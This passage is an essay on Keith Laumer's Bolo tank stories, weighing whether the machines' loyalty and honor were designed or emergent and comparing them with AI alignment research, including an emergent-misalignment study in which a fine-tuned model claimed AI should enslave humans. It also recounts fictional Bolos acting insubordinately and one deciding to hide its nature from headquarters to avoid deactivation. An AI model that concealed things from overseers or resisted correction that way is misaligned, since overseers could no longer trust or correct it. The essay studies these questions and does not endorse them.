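# Honor, loyalty and built-in values in Keith Laumer's Bolo stories

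## Keith Laumer, the Bolo stories and the question they raise

The Bolo stories are a series of military science fiction by the American writer Keith Laumer (1925–1993), who published eight of them between 1960 and 1986. Bolos are giant tanks. The early models are simple machines, but the later ones think, talk and remember, and they serve together in a military unit called the Dinochrome Brigade. These self-aware Bolos fight for the honor of the Brigade, for the machines beside them and for their human commander, and they often die doing it. The stories raise the question of whether engineers built honor and loyalty into the tanks or whether the tanks came to have them without anyone planning it.

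### A writer from the services

Laumer wrote about soldiers and officials from experience. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laumer, Keith*, he served in the army from 1943 to 1945 and in the Air Force from 1953 to 1956, then joined the US Foreign Service, and returned to the Air Force as a captain in 1960. His first story came out in April 1959, and the first Bolo story followed late in 1960, in his second year in print. He wrote a great deal over the next decade, until a stroke in 1971 slowed him down. Five of the eight stories date from before the stroke and three from after.

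His other well-known series follows Jame Retief, a diplomat who sorts out trouble on alien planets while his superiors bungle it. The two series share an attitude to rank. David Weber, in the *Introduction* to a 2010 collection of Bolo fiction, observes that Laumer thought little of the diplomatic corps and had no great respect for the most senior officers. His typical hero is a subordinate who sees what has to be done and does it despite opposition from the high command. This attitude probably extends to the tanks. A Bolo obeys its Commander, the particular human officer whose orders it accepts as legitimate, and Laumer shows much less interest in obedience to rank as such.

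Laumer also wrote about old soldiers. In *Three 1960s Bolo stories by Keith Laumer*, the blogger mporcius (2019) notices how often a worn-out veteran, human or machine, returns to duty in these plots, and guesses that Laumer felt veterans had not received the recognition they deserved. Weber suspects something similar. If they are right, a simple, sound explanation for the Bolos' military virtues is that Laumer wanted to write about soldiers and gave his tanks the character of soldiers. This does not explain how the tanks acquire that character within the stories.

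### What a Bolo is

In the stories, Bolos are a product line that begins with tanks from General Motors in Detroit and runs through several dozen models over the centuries, each with a Mark number. Laumer wrote a mock technical history of them for the first collection in 1976, and an extract from SF Gateway covers the move to self-direction. The Mark XV Model M was the first Bolo to run with nobody on board. Military leaders then worried that an enemy might capture one and use it, which led to the Mark XX Model B, a tank that directed itself. It was also, in the history's words, "quite incidentally" self-aware. The High Command received it coolly and professed to believe that a tank without an operator might run amok.

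So self-awareness, at least in this account, was a by-product of a security measure. It is harder to say whether loyalty was too. A tank that captors cannot use must be able to tell its own side's orders from theirs, which suggests that the engineers wanted some sort of loyalty even if they never set out to build a mind. But that is an inference, and it covers only a narrow loyalty, obeying the right side's orders, which falls well short of honor and comradeship.

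### Laumer's eight stories

The survey *Bolos* goes through Laumer's own stories in the order in which he wrote them, with their magazines and dates:

- "Combat Unit" (*The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, November 1960): a crippled fighting machine wakes up in enemy hands.
- "Courier" (*If*, September 1961, under the title "The Frozen Planet"): Retief meets an antique Bolo and disables it.
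- "The Night of the Trolls" (*Worlds of Tomorrow*, October 1963): an astronaut comes out of decades of suspended animation into a ruined America where Bolos still stand guard.
- "The Last Command" (*Analog*, January 1967): construction work rouses a buried Bolo, which takes the nearby city for an enemy fortress.
- "A Relic of War" (*Analog*, October 1969): a government man comes to switch off an old Bolo that a small town has made its mascot.
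- "Field Test" (*Analog*, March 1976): an army short of options sends an untried, self-aware Bolo into battle.
- "Rogue Bolo" (1986): a Bolo much cleverer than the people around it takes an alien threat into its own hands.
- "Final Mission" (1986): two boys accidentally start up a museum-piece Bolo as invaders arrive.

Laumer invented the thinking machines before he called them Bolos. Weber points out that the word "Bolo" never occurs in "Combat Unit". He believes that Laumer needed a name for a fearsome tank in "Courier", liked the one he came up with, and later gave it to the thinking machines of the earlier story.

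Two of the eight reveal little about a machine's values, because their machines have hardly any. The Bolo in "Courier" weighs fifty tons and has a man inside it. In Project Gutenberg's text of the story, Retief and a ship's cook beat it by crawling underneath and working the jacks that lift one of its tracks off the ground. *The Night of the Trolls* (Laumer, 1963) describes a much bigger machine, an unmanned Mark II on automatic sentry duty. It blasts a burning scrap of paper because the paper is giving off heat, then aims its guns at a convoy and fires them twice, although they have been empty for years. Then it goes back on patrol. The later Bolos have more than this doggedness, which is faithful only in the way a thermostat is faithful to a temperature and which nobody would call honor.

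*A Plague of Demons*, a Laumer novel from the same years, provides a different kind of contrast. Aliens steal human brains and install them in war machines, and the hero leads a revolt after becoming one of these machines. They are not strictly Bolos, but the novel shows that Laumer could imagine a fighting machine with loyalties that its builders had neither chosen nor managed to remove, and that he expected such a machine to turn on its builders.

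*Bolo: The Annals of the Dinochrome Brigade* (1976) and *Rogue Bolo* (1986) collected the stories, and *The Compleat Bolo* (1990) later put them in one volume. Laumer expanded "The Night of the Trolls" into a novel, *The Stars Must Wait* (1990), which SF Encyclopedia calls weak.

Most Bolo fiction is by writers other than Laumer. Alan Brown (2016), in *Who Guards the Guards?*, counted six anthologies and seven novels that others had added since Laumer's death, and Weber, who wrote some of this later fiction, says there is far more of it than Laumer produced. The publisher, Baen (1997), lists *The Compleat Bolo* as "by" Laumer and four anthologies as "created by" him. This distinction matters for the question of where the values come from, because the later books tend to start with an answer. In the blurb for one of Weber's volumes, Baen states that designers made the Bolos' artificial intelligences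 to selflessly serve and protect humans. To find out whether Laumer would have agreed, we need to look at his own eight stories.

### The code

Laumer's Bolos have a soldier's code. They have nothing like the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules in Isaac Asimov's stories that forbid a robot to harm people. Brown points out that such laws would make no sense in a weapon.

Laumer gives the fullest picture of these built-in values in *Combat Unit*, which the machine narrates. Obedience is central to them. The machine's oldest memories include its Commander's voice and, with it, the words loyalty, obedience and comradeship. The machine is selective about whom it obeys, and ignores a stranger's order to keep still because the voice is not the Commander's. Later, when it cannot reach its Commander, it takes charge of the other tanks and trusts that the Commander will understand.

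The machine feels comradeship with its fellow tanks. Cut off and half blind, it wishes they were beside it. When it first regains some strength, it uses much of it to find and wake them, and the survivors mourn the one that does not answer. They also take pride in their unit. The Brigade has a battle anthem, and the machine wears its decorations as a row of gold-and-enamel crests on its turret. It is stunned to find that turret rusted and stripped.

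Courage and sacrifice are easiest to see in a battle the machine remembers, in which it blows off its own treads to keep moving toward an enemy missile launcher. Weber stresses that a Bolo goes ahead knowing exactly what is about to happen to it. He also thinks sacrifice, more than anything else, separates the Bolo stories from the Retief stories, where the hero generally walks away with a drink in his hand.

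The other stories with thinking Bolos show much the same character, mostly from the viewpoint of people nearby. It is less clear where that character comes from. Brown writes in his review that the machines "are programmed to respect classic military virtues", and names honor, camaraderie, bravery and dedication. He later describes "Field Test", in which the new Bolo's actions surprise the military leadership. Both statements can be true, because engineers might install loyalty on purpose and still have no idea what a loyal tank will do under fire. But then it is hard to say whether the behavior that surprised them was part of the design.

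### Why the stories may not agree

There is good reason not to apply one story's answer to the rest. Weber says Laumer was "all over the map" about when each model appeared, how big it was and when real self-awareness came in. In "Field Test", the first self-aware Bolo is Denny, a Mark XX that fights on an unnamed colony planet. In "Rogue Bolo", it is Caesar, a Mark XXX built by an Empire in Earth's own solar system. "A Relic of War" contradicts that history, because its Bolo, Bobby, is a Mark XXV, an earlier model than Caesar, yet says "I" throughout and plainly knows what it is.

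The Bolos' sizes are also inconsistent. The Bolo in "Courier" weighs fifty tons and is much smaller than the Mark II in "The Night of the Trolls", which is as big as a freighter and comes from a much earlier time. Readers have added their own mistakes. *Bolos* lists the machine in "Combat Unit" as a Mark XXXIII, but the machine calls itself a Mark XXXI.

Weber does not hold any of this against Laumer, whose strength was action and whose readers forgave him a lot. Brown also had the impression that Laumer had no fixed future history and put the individual story first. This matters a good deal for the present question because the Bolos' character is consistent from story to story but their history is not, and the origin of a value is part of that history. "Combat Unit" may show loyalty as a component while "Field Test" shows it as a surprise. Neither account has to be rejected, but each is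 evidence only about the machine in its own story.

### Some terms

Researchers who work on the aims of AI systems have words for the distinctions that the stories keep running into.

An *engineered value* is an aim or loyalty that designers deliberately put into a machine. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes has engineered one. An *emergent value* is one that a machine develops without its designers having planned it, as when a chatbot learns to flatter because the people who graded its answers liked flattery. The two can overlap, because designers may plan a general trait and get a particular form of it that they never pictured. A tank whose builders wanted it to be reliable may well have developed a sense of honor in this way.

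*Value alignment* is the problem of making an AI system's aims agree with what people want, or with what they ought to want. A household robot that keeps the place tidy by throwing out its owner's letters is badly aligned. *Value loading* is the part of that problem concerned with getting the chosen values into the system. For instance, someone who has chosen honesty still has to find the code, instructions or training examples that will make a machine honest.

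*Corrigibility* is a system's readiness to let authorized people correct it or shut it down. An autopilot that gives up the controls whenever the pilot asks for them is corrigible. Corrigibility differs from having good aims, and the Bolo stories show each without the other. Caesar, in "Rogue Bolo", is insubordinate but stays loyal to humanity's real interests. The buried tank in "The Last Command" is thoroughly dutiful, but it is heading for a city full of civilians.

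### What kind of evidence the stories hold

The stories offer three kinds of evidence about whether the Bolos' values are engineered or emergent. A machine may examine itself and report what it finds, as the one in "Combat Unit" does. Officers may send a new machine into battle and compare its behavior with what they expected, as in "Field Test". A machine may also stay in service or storage for so long that its original orders no longer fit the world, so that its behavior shows which values it has kept.

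The stories show what Laumer imagined, not how machines behave, because a writer can make a tank loyal by writing that it is. Comparing them with research on real AI systems is still worthwhile, since some of the problems look similar, but that similarity does not show that the researchers took anything from Laumer.

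## Evidence from inside the machine: loyalty as a designed part

Looking inside a machine is the most direct way to find out whether someone installed its loyalty, and in "Combat Unit" the Bolo does this itself. For comparison, two of the other stories have Bolos with no loyalty at all, and in both a tank ends up working for the wrong people.

### Tanks that serve whoever has the controls

People in "The Night of the Trolls" live in fear of two Bolos, which they call trolls. One is the Mark II sentry with the empty guns, which has kept scavengers out of an old missile base for twenty years. The other is a Mark III at the palace gate of a local warlord, the Baron. His subjects believe he commands it, but he cannot go within fifty yards of it. The Baron is Toby Mallon, a former shipmate of the hero, Jackson. Another shipmate, Banner, set the tank to fire on anyone who came close except the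 ship's crew, and deliberately left Mallon off the list. Mallon caused Banner's death long ago, but the order is still in force, and there are human bones in the weeds around the tank.

Laumer shows that the tank's apparent loyalty to Banner is easily undone. The tank recognizes crew members by an electropass, an oval of clear plastic that gives off a signal when it resonates with one person's brain waves. Mallon has a box of these passes, but each works only for its owner. So he chains Jackson by the ankle to a cable, sends him in, and threatens to switch on the current if he is not out within a minute. Jackson climbs aboard and presses the Cancel key, which ends Banner's order. Mallon then drives the tank, which Banner had set against him, off to war.

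The electropass is a decent test of identity, but it cannot show whether its carrier is a prisoner, and the tank has no other way to tell friend from foe.

The Mark II shows no better judgment. When Jackson walks up to it with his pass, it raises its guns to point over his head, and he feels that it knows him. Then he gets in, cancels its orders too, and uses it to lure Mallon's tank into an open missile silo. The magazine's introduction to the story described a machine that "had forgotten it had friends", which gives the tank too much credit, because it had only ever had a list. In *The Frozen Planet* (Laumer, 1961), the magazine version of "Courier", gangsters use an antique Bolo, which threatens a control tower for them as readily as it would have defended one.

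### The fear of capture

In Laumer's mock history of the Bolos, this weakness led to the self-directing Mark XX, which presumably has no Cancel key for a captor to press. In the SF Gateway extract, Laumer calls the danger of capture perhaps unlikely but says that it worried military leaders constantly.

The tank's own side has no such key either. This was roughly the worry behind the High Command's talk of tanks running amok. Laumer writes that the officers only "professed" to believe it, so he may have thought they were exaggerating, but the worry is a fair one. Awful Agent's *The Compleat Bolo*, a literary agency's page for the collected stories, presents the Bolos as a seeming solution to the old military problem of how to stop your defenders from turning on you. Preventing theft makes this problem worse, because the harder it is for a stranger to take over a tank, the more its owners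 have to rely on what the tank itself wants.

A loyalty that belonged to the machine would deal with both worries. Sixteen years before the mock history, Laumer had written a story about a thinking tank in enemy hands, the case that worried the military leaders.

### The machine examines itself

"Combat Unit" opens with the machine obeying an order it dislikes. It rolls into an armored room that looks like a trap, and the door closes. It has very little power and no working memory. It calls its Command Unit for advice and gets no answer. Then an emergency power source comes on automatically, and the machine begins to search its own circuits for the fault.

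During this search, the machine samples its memory banks and estimates that 98.92 percent of them are intact but disconnected. It finds that its main combat circuit is off and switches it back on. It then finds a dark, vague region blocking its link to Command, and cuts that region off without yet knowing what is wrong there. It reconsiders the order that sent it into the room only after doing this. It plays back its record of the moments before it entered and traces the order to the region it has just cut off. The order had reached it through its own command center, where it passed for a real one, but had not come from the Command Unit. The machine concludes that this was "not a legal command" and that the enemy has tricked it.

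A voice from a loudspeaker now tells the machine to stay where it is. The machine ignores the order because the voice is not its Commander's. It sends heat along the speaker cable until the creature at the microphone yells, and it enjoys the moment.

All of this happens before the machine looks into its personality center, the basic data cell that holds its identity. It looks there because it has just seen its rusted hull and wants to know how long it has been out of action, and it remembers that the center keeps a record of its battle honors. To reach that record, it has to pass through everything else. The center begins with simple lessons in perception: what light and sound are, hard and soft, big and little. The Commander's voice and the words loyalty, obedience and comradeship follow. The machine then finds a picture of itself as strong, proud and at peace when doing its job, along with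 a fear of oblivion and the thought that it must not let itself be destroyed. The parades, medals and battles come last, in a section for experience.

The machine then listens in on its captors. A general is threatening to execute the engineer responsible. The engineer says he cut out the memory and most of the basic circuits, and that the result "should have been a docile slave". They try to disable the machine with high voltage. It stores the current, sabotages the power plant at the other end of the cable, and leaves through the hole where the walls had been, nearly two minutes after it came in.

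Outside, it finds fourteen of the Brigade's twenty units rusting on a ramp. All but one answer its call. It feeds them power, takes command, and leads them to an enemy settlement 23.45 kilometers away, where they break open the dome and use the power station to send a distress signal. More than two and a half hours later, a human voice replies. After they exchange codes, the speaker says he is the new acting Commander and tells the machine that it has been inactive for 300 years. The other Brigades are gone, and the war is a stalemate between two sides that have lost most of their technology. He orders the tanks to hold their position until help comes, even if they are destroyed. No human ship can travel faster than light any more, so the machine works out that help will take 47.128 years. It does not seem to mind, and starts playing Bizet and thinking about the nature of time.

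### How much this proves

The case that someone engineered this loyalty is strong. The words are in a part of the machine that exists to hold its identity, and they come before the section for experience, among the things it needs to function at all. The tanks also keep the Brigade's battle anthem in what Laumer calls their "morale centers", which strongly suggests that somebody decided the tanks should have morale.

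A small detail near the end also supports this. While planning its free time, the machine looks forward to investigating the "unnatural disciplines" of entropy that its human designers put into its circuits. So it knows that it has designers and finds some of their work odd, but it never says this about its loyalty, which it treats as simply its own.

It is less clear how the designers gave the Bolos their loyalty. Brown says that the Bolos are programmed, and the machine uses the same word of itself. But the opening of the personality center reads more like early teaching than programming. Somebody is teaching a new mind that this is light and this is sound, and the Commander's voice is one of the first things it hears. The machine may have learned loyalty from him as a child learns it from a parent. The loyalty would still be engineered, since the people who arranged the lessons knew what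 they wanted to teach, but the machine would have acquired it through experience, and the result would have been less certain.

The loyalty's survival in captivity is weaker evidence than it looks. The captors admit that they never mastered the science behind the Bolos. They had mostly disconnected things, and the narrator finds nearly all of its memory still there once it begins to look. Until the narrator woke up, though, the disconnection worked. The enemy had removed the tanks' guns and used the tanks as wrecking machines, and when the narrator inspects the others, it concludes that they have all been slaves, with their personality centers cut out. If loyalty is a part, someone can disconnect it and the rest of the machine will still work. Self-directing tanks were therefore captured, as the military leaders in the mock history had feared, though the captors used them for demolition rather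 than as weapons.

This period of slavery also raises a doubt about the machine's testimony. The machine can look inward to learn what its values are, but this is a much less reliable way to learn who put them there. In one of the few memories it recovers from those years, it stands in the rain among its mutilated comrades, notices the rust and the missing antennae, and accepts the scene as normal, without alarm. Its sense of what was normal depended on which of its parts were connected. If the engineer had been cleverer and had written loyalty to his own general into the personality center, the machine would probably have found that loyalty there and felt just as sure that it was its own.

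The center also cannot account for everything the machine does. Before opening it, the machine had already wished for its comrades, traced the false order and defied the loudspeaker. But the center may have been working in the background all along, since the machine says it could not exist as an integrated being without it. In that case, opening the center let the machine see its loyalties but did not activate them.

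### Judgement, and a recorded code

The best evidence that some of the machine's behavior is unplanned is what it does without orders. It takes command, which it calls unprecedented, so it cannot be following a procedure. It has also just said that the tanks are lost without leadership, yet it leads them.

Still, the machine can act in a new way without having a new value. It takes over because the Brigade needs a leader and because it expects the Commander to approve, and both reasons come from the loyalties in its personality center. The other tanks follow without question because they have worked out the same answer for themselves. Since they all reach it at once, their shared design and training are a likelier explanation than one machine's character having grown in its own direction.

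The fear of oblivion is a better candidate. The personality center holds both this fear and the loyalties, and Laumer mentions no rule for which should take priority. In practice, loyalty always does. In the battle it remembers, the machine parks itself on top of a missile tube, and it later accepts without complaint the new Commander's order to hold out to destruction. Perhaps its designers ranked the two somewhere else, or perhaps the machine settled the matter itself over many campaigns, in which case its courage is partly its own work. The story does not give enough evidence to decide.

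Its judgement is also less impressive when someone does give it orders. It gets three in the story, all from strangers. The captors order it into the room through its own command center, and it obeys. They order it to keep still through a loudspeaker, and it refuses because the voice is wrong. The acting Commander orders it by radio to hold its position, and although his voice is just as unfamiliar, it obeys because it receives an identification code. The machine sensibly asks for this code, because the reply to its distress call had ignored the usual form and asked for a position that the signal itself should have given away. It notices that the code it gets back is a recording, but accepts it anyway because it is "programmed to accept this". Then it sends the exact location of the last surviving Brigade.

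A recording proves only that the sender has a copy. Anyone who had captured a human headquarters in the last 300 years might have one, and the machine has learned that same day that a false order can look genuine. Laumer gives no sign that the message is a trick, and the story works better if it is real. Still, the designers built a tank that a clumsy captor could not talk out of its loyalty, but that would give it to anyone with the right tape. In this respect, the Mark XXXI is not much more secure than the Mark III with its electropass.

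### Virtues in place of laws

Asimov's Three Laws, which Brown contrasts with the Bolos' military virtues, make a good comparison because they are also built in. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second.

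Asimov's laws and the Bolo's virtues overlap more than Brown's contrast suggests, since both include obedience and self-preservation. But Asimov ranks his laws, so it is always clear which one gives way, while the Bolo's personality center holds its virtues unranked. In place of Asimov's ban on harm, Laumer has loyalty and comradeship, which cover only the machine's own side. When the tanks break open the enemy dome, they meet no resistance. The machine had described the dome as a population center, but it never mentions what became of the population, and nothing in its code gives it a reason to.

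Brown begins his review with the old question of who guards the guards, and suggests that in the best possible world a soldier's honor and loyalty are themselves a check on military power. That seems right for the army's own country, though even there it depends on the virtues being as sound as they look. It is little comfort to anyone else. Brown doubts that anyone will ever build a machine as loyal and wise as a Bolo.

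### Getting values into real systems

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes the problem of value loading, which is how to give an artificial agent a value that it will pursue for its own sake. A programmer cannot just type in "happiness", because the definition has to end in terms that a computer can process, and nobody knew how to write one. Laumer skips this step by putting the word "loyalty" in the data cell and having the machine simply know what it means.

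Language models avoid part of Bostrom's difficulty because they pick up ordinary human concepts from the text they learn from. Developers still have to choose the values and get the model to keep them. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written by Anthropic for its AI model Claude, distinguishes two ways of guiding a model: giving it clear rules, or cultivating good judgement and sound values that it can apply case by case. Rules are easier to predict and check, but they go wrong when a model follows them rigidly in situations where they no longer serve their purpose. Anthropic generally prefers judgement, and tries to explain the rules it does set. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways. The Bolo gets very little explanation. Its personality center has only the bare words, and the nearest thing to a reason is the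 anthem, which describes the tanks as ancient and worthy.

Anthropic also keeps some firm rules, such as the ban on helping with biological weapons that Azar (2026) cites in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. According to Anthropic, rules make the most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. All three conditions apply to deciding whose orders a giant tank should obey. By that reasoning, the Bolo's designers were right to settle the question with a rule, but they made the mistake of choosing one that a recording could satisfy.

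A bigger difference is that the Bolo reads the values it actually has when it opens its personality center, while Claude's constitution states the values Anthropic hopes Claude will have. Azar reports that the company uses the constitution directly in training, including to rank the model's responses. But Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior may not always match the document, so people have to observe what the model does to find out whether it has those values.

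## Evidence from a trial: honor that the designers did not expect

In "Field Test", people learn about a Bolo's values by watching it fight. The Bolo is Unit DNE, or Denny, the first self-aware Mark XX, and the army has never tried it in combat. According to *Bolos*, Laumer told the story in memos, letters and conversations, so much of what the reader learns about Denny comes from the people around it. Bick notes in *Reading Around in Old SF Magazines* that the story's many viewpoints include Denny's own.

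### The battle for Cold City

The western Concordiat is at war with the eastern People's Republic, whose attack forces the people of Cold City to evacuate. Brown says that the military leaders have mixed feelings about using Denny and do so out of desperation. In Weber's later story "Miles to Go", a Bolo looks back on the episode and names two of the machine's supporters, Doctor Chin and General Bates, who had to overcome opposition before Denny could show that a self-directed tank worked.

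Bick did not see why the decision was so hard, since the army presumably still had older models that would have done the job. The complaint is fair, because the Mark XV already ran without a crew. We can also conclude less from the battle, because nobody tests an older, mindless Bolo against the same enemy.

Denny confronts the attackers, and they bombard it with nuclear weapons. The military observers are sure that it will retreat to save itself, but it advances, breaks the enemy line and throws the attackers back. The radiation is killing it, but before it dies the project manager finds out why it did not pull back. Its answer, "For the honor of the regiment," is the last line of the story.

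The observers had some reason to expect a retreat. A machine that values its own survival should retreat from nuclear bombing, and Laumer had already given the Bolo in "Combat Unit" a fear of oblivion. The High Command in SF Gateway's extract worries instead that the tanks will run amok. Neither group seems to have considered that the tank might have roughly the same goals as they did.

Brown calls the outcome "a triumph of military virtues over common sense", but the advance may have made tactical sense. It worked, and enemies will hesitate to use nuclear weapons on a tank that is among their own troops. Denny may have calculated this faster than the observers could, so the advance alone does not prove that Denny cared about honor.

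### Where the honor might have come from

Perhaps somebody installed the sense of honor and the observers overlooked it. Brown's remark that the Bolos are programmed with military virtues supports this explanation. The people who predicted a retreat were also soldiers, who may not have known what the engineers had put into the machine. But this doesn't easily explain why the project manager needed to find out, since someone who had ordered a sense of honor for the tank would presumably recognize it at work. Still, the designers might have included honor without believing that it would outweigh survival under nuclear attack, much as an army may teach every recruit about courage without relying on them to show it.

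Denny may instead have learned honor from military history that its builders gave it for other reasons. The wording of its answer favors this. A regiment's honor is something that earlier members have earned and later ones can lose, but Denny is the first of its kind and is fighting its first battle, so it cannot have picked up the idea by serving beside other thinking tanks. The idea must have come from people, and regimental histories seem a more natural source for the phrase than code. But *Bolos*, Brown and Bick do not mention what the builders had put into Denny's memory. Fans describe Bolos as full of human military history, but they are summing up a series mostly written by people other than Laumer.

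A third possibility is that honor arose as a by-product of giving a machine a mission and a mind. A machine that became conscious by accident, as in the mock history, might become honorable by accident too. The main evidence for this is the observers' surprise, which is weak evidence because it shows only that they knew of no plan to build honor in. This explanation also doesn't account for the word "regiment".

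A mixture of the last two seems most likely. The builders wanted a tank that understood war, so they gave it human material to learn from, and the tank adopted the values in it. Honor would then be an emergent value, although it formed entirely from material that people supplied. This is a guess, and a single line in the story about Denny's programming could disprove it.

An army with more tanks could test whether engineers installed Denny's honor or it came from the library. If engineers had installed it, they would have a record of doing so, and every Mark XX should behave as Denny did. If it came from the library, a tank with the same circuits but only a gunnery manual to read should retreat. Laumer's army can't make this comparison because it has only one tank, which is destroyed after one battle.

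The Bolos in "Combat Unit" don't settle the question either, even if the two stories share a history. Their loyalty looks designed, but it could still have been unplanned in the first machine, because an army that had won a battle thanks to a trait its designers had not planned would have every reason to build that trait into the next model.

### What Denny's answer can prove

Like the self-examination in "Combat Unit", Denny's own statement can reveal a value without revealing where the value came from. This limits it as evidence, even though nobody else was in a position to know why Denny acted as it did. A soldier who fights for the honor of his regiment may have learned to do so from his father, a drill sergeant or the men beside him, and he could truthfully give the same answer in each case. Denny could too, whether its honor was installed, learned or accidental.

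Denny's answer does not prove its motive either. Suppose Denny had calculated that attacking gave it the best chance of stopping the enemy, and had also learned how soldiers talk about such things. It might well have given the same six words when asked for a reason. It would not have to be lying, because a machine can be wrong about which of its calculations led it to attack.

Denny's actions are better evidence than its words. A machine can talk about honor without risking anything, but Denny died driving on through nuclear fire, which a machine concerned mainly with survival would not have done. Together, the act and the answer make it fairly likely that Denny acted from something we could reasonably call honor.

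### Rules that later writers added

Later writers took up Denny's last words. In 1993 Baen Books published *Honor of the Regiment*, the first anthology of Bolo stories by authors other than Laumer. But these writers also gave the Bolos explicit rules, so anyone who reads the later books before "Field Test" may assume that Denny was following those rules.

One of these rules appears in the first anthology. In *The Ghost of Resartus*, Stasheff (1993) describes a farming colony where centuries-old Bolos pull plows with their guns still loaded. A settler assures a nervous newcomer that "a Bolo won't fire on a human", and another says that the machines' programming prevents them from taking a dislike to someone. The settlers may be repeating folklore. The second also remarks that if the newcomer were an enemy and the tank did fire, he would never know what hit him, which suggests that the rule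 may have exceptions. Denny cannot have had a rule against firing on humans, because the army it attacks is human.

Weber added a much more elaborate set of controls in "Miles to Go", which Baen dates to 1995. In the chapter available from Baen Books, he explains that the early self-aware Bolos had crude and fairly "bloodthirsty" personalities, and that their makers feared them. The makers therefore split each machine's mind into separate subsystems that came together only in battle. Outside combat, a Bolo had almost no initiative and depended on humans for direction, with several layers of override programming in case it misbehaved.

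Weber also shows how the restrictions made a senile Bolo more likely to go rogue. Fighting was the only thing these Bolos knew how to do on their own, so if an old machine's safeguards failed, the part of it that fought would wake up. The Dinochrome Brigade spent decades hunting down abandoned machines and burning out their command centers.

This history fits "Field Test" badly. Laumer's observers expect Denny to run away, but officers who had built a bloodthirsty tank would expect it to charge and would worry about how to stop it.

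Weber's heroine is Nike, an experimental Bolo whose designer, Major Stavrakas, left out many of the usual limits and made it able to play hunches and feel emotions. Nike estimates a chance of about 91 percent that headquarters would have it deactivated if they knew what it was. It decides that it has no strict duty to tell them, because its systems are working as Stavrakas designed them, and then worries that it has become a "rules lawyer". It also notices itself starting to care about its Commander as a person, and wonders whether this is a flaw. Weber's story, too, shows a value growing beyond the machine's design, although Stavrakas had at least meant Nike to have feelings.

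The last of Weber's safeguards is a program that erases a Bolo's mind if the Bolo refuses an authorized order. It kills Nike, who has refused to obey a traitorous officer. The program can detect disobedience, but not whether the disobedient machine is the loyal one.

Fans describe another safeguard, the Resartus Protocol, but Laumer supplied only the word "Resartus". In "Courier", it is the model name of the antique tank that Retief disables, and the protocol probably takes its name from Stasheff's title. According to Keith Laumer Wiki's *The Mark XV B*, the protocol was a final protection against slow, general malfunction, and it worked through emotion, specifically loyalty, which gave the Bolos their character. If Laumer had invented it, it would answer the question about Denny, who would be loyal because designers had made loyalty the foundation of every Bolo's mind.

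The wiki's account is also hard to believe because it has designers installing the protocol in the Mark XV, which the same page lists as not self-aware. They would have given an emotion to a machine that could not feel it. Other fans describe the protocol as a fallback that shuts down a failing Bolo's mind, which does not sound like a virtue.

In *The Road to Damascus*, a later novel by John Ringo and Linda Evans, built-in loyalty causes trouble. According to Publishers Weekly, radicals take over a planet's government and try to use its Bolo to destroy their class enemies. The order creates a conflict within the Bolo's core programming, and the machine begins to question why it exists. Ringo and Evans assume that the values are programmed and ask what happens when they conflict. Laumer's observers have not reached that question because they do not know that Denny has any values besides survival.

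### Unplanned values in language models

In trials of real AI systems, researchers have found values that nobody planned. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

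The team also trained other copies for comparison, which Laumer's army could not do. A copy trained on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did a copy trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it for a security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. A likely explanation is that the model picked up the character implied by the examples, someone who quietly sabotages the people asking for help. If Denny did learn honor from a library, it may have learned similarly, by picking up the character of the soldiers it read about.

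Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values that had formed during ordinary training. They gave models many choices between two outcomes and calculated how much each model seemed to value each outcome. The choices of more capable models were more consistent with one another, as if the models had a stable scale of preferences. Developers are very unlikely to have wanted some of these preferences. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

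This result depends on how the researchers asked the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, point out that the models had to pick one of the two outcomes. When they let GPT-4o call the outcomes equally good, it mostly did, and much of the apparent ranking of nationalities disappeared. This is a strong criticism of the figure about lives, but it does not explain why larger models chose more consistently. The choices were also a form of self-report. The models lost nothing by making them, and none had to act on a preference as Denny did.

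The main difference is that Denny's unplanned value in "Field Test" is welcome because it wins the battle, while the developers would want to remove the values in these experiments. But Denny's observers had no more warning than the developers did, and they discovered its values in the middle of a war. If Denny had learned from the same histories that sensible soldiers live to fight another day, it would have retreated as the observers predicted, and nobody would have thought to ask it why.

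## Evidence from machines left in service: obedience, judgement and retirement

A Bolo can outlast its war by centuries. In "The Last Command", "A Relic of War" and "Final Mission", Laumer writes about old tanks whose enemies have gone and whose officers are mostly dead. Caesar, in "Rogue Bolo", is a new machine, but it soon decides that the people in charge of it are unfit for the job. All four machines have much the same soldierly character as Denny, and the stories show how they behave without a suitable commander.

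### A loyal tank and the wrong city

The Bolo in "The Last Command" came out of its final battle damaged and dangerously radioactive. Repairs would have cost too much, so its owners switched it off and buried it deep underground. Steve (2021), in *Diary Review*, puts the end of the war seventy years before the story begins. The tank wakes when engineers start building a spaceport. Disoriented, it mistakes the nearby city for an enemy fortress and sets out to finish its last order, to attack.

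The engineers fail to stop it. James Sanders, an old lieutenant who once served with Bolos and whose voice the tank accepts, succeeds. The radiation will kill anyone who gets close. According to *Bolos*, Sanders knows this and doesn't care, since he gets to ride in a Bolo once more before he dies. *Bolos* also calls the tank Denny and identifies it as the machine in "Field Test". This is probably a mistake, because Denny dies after its battle at Cold City, and "Field Test" came out nine years after this story.

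The buried tank is still fully loyal and wants to defend its own side. Only its information is wrong. A cowardly tank would have stayed in the ground, and a lazy one might have waited for instructions. This tank threatens a whole city because its loyalty makes it act on an out-of-date belief.

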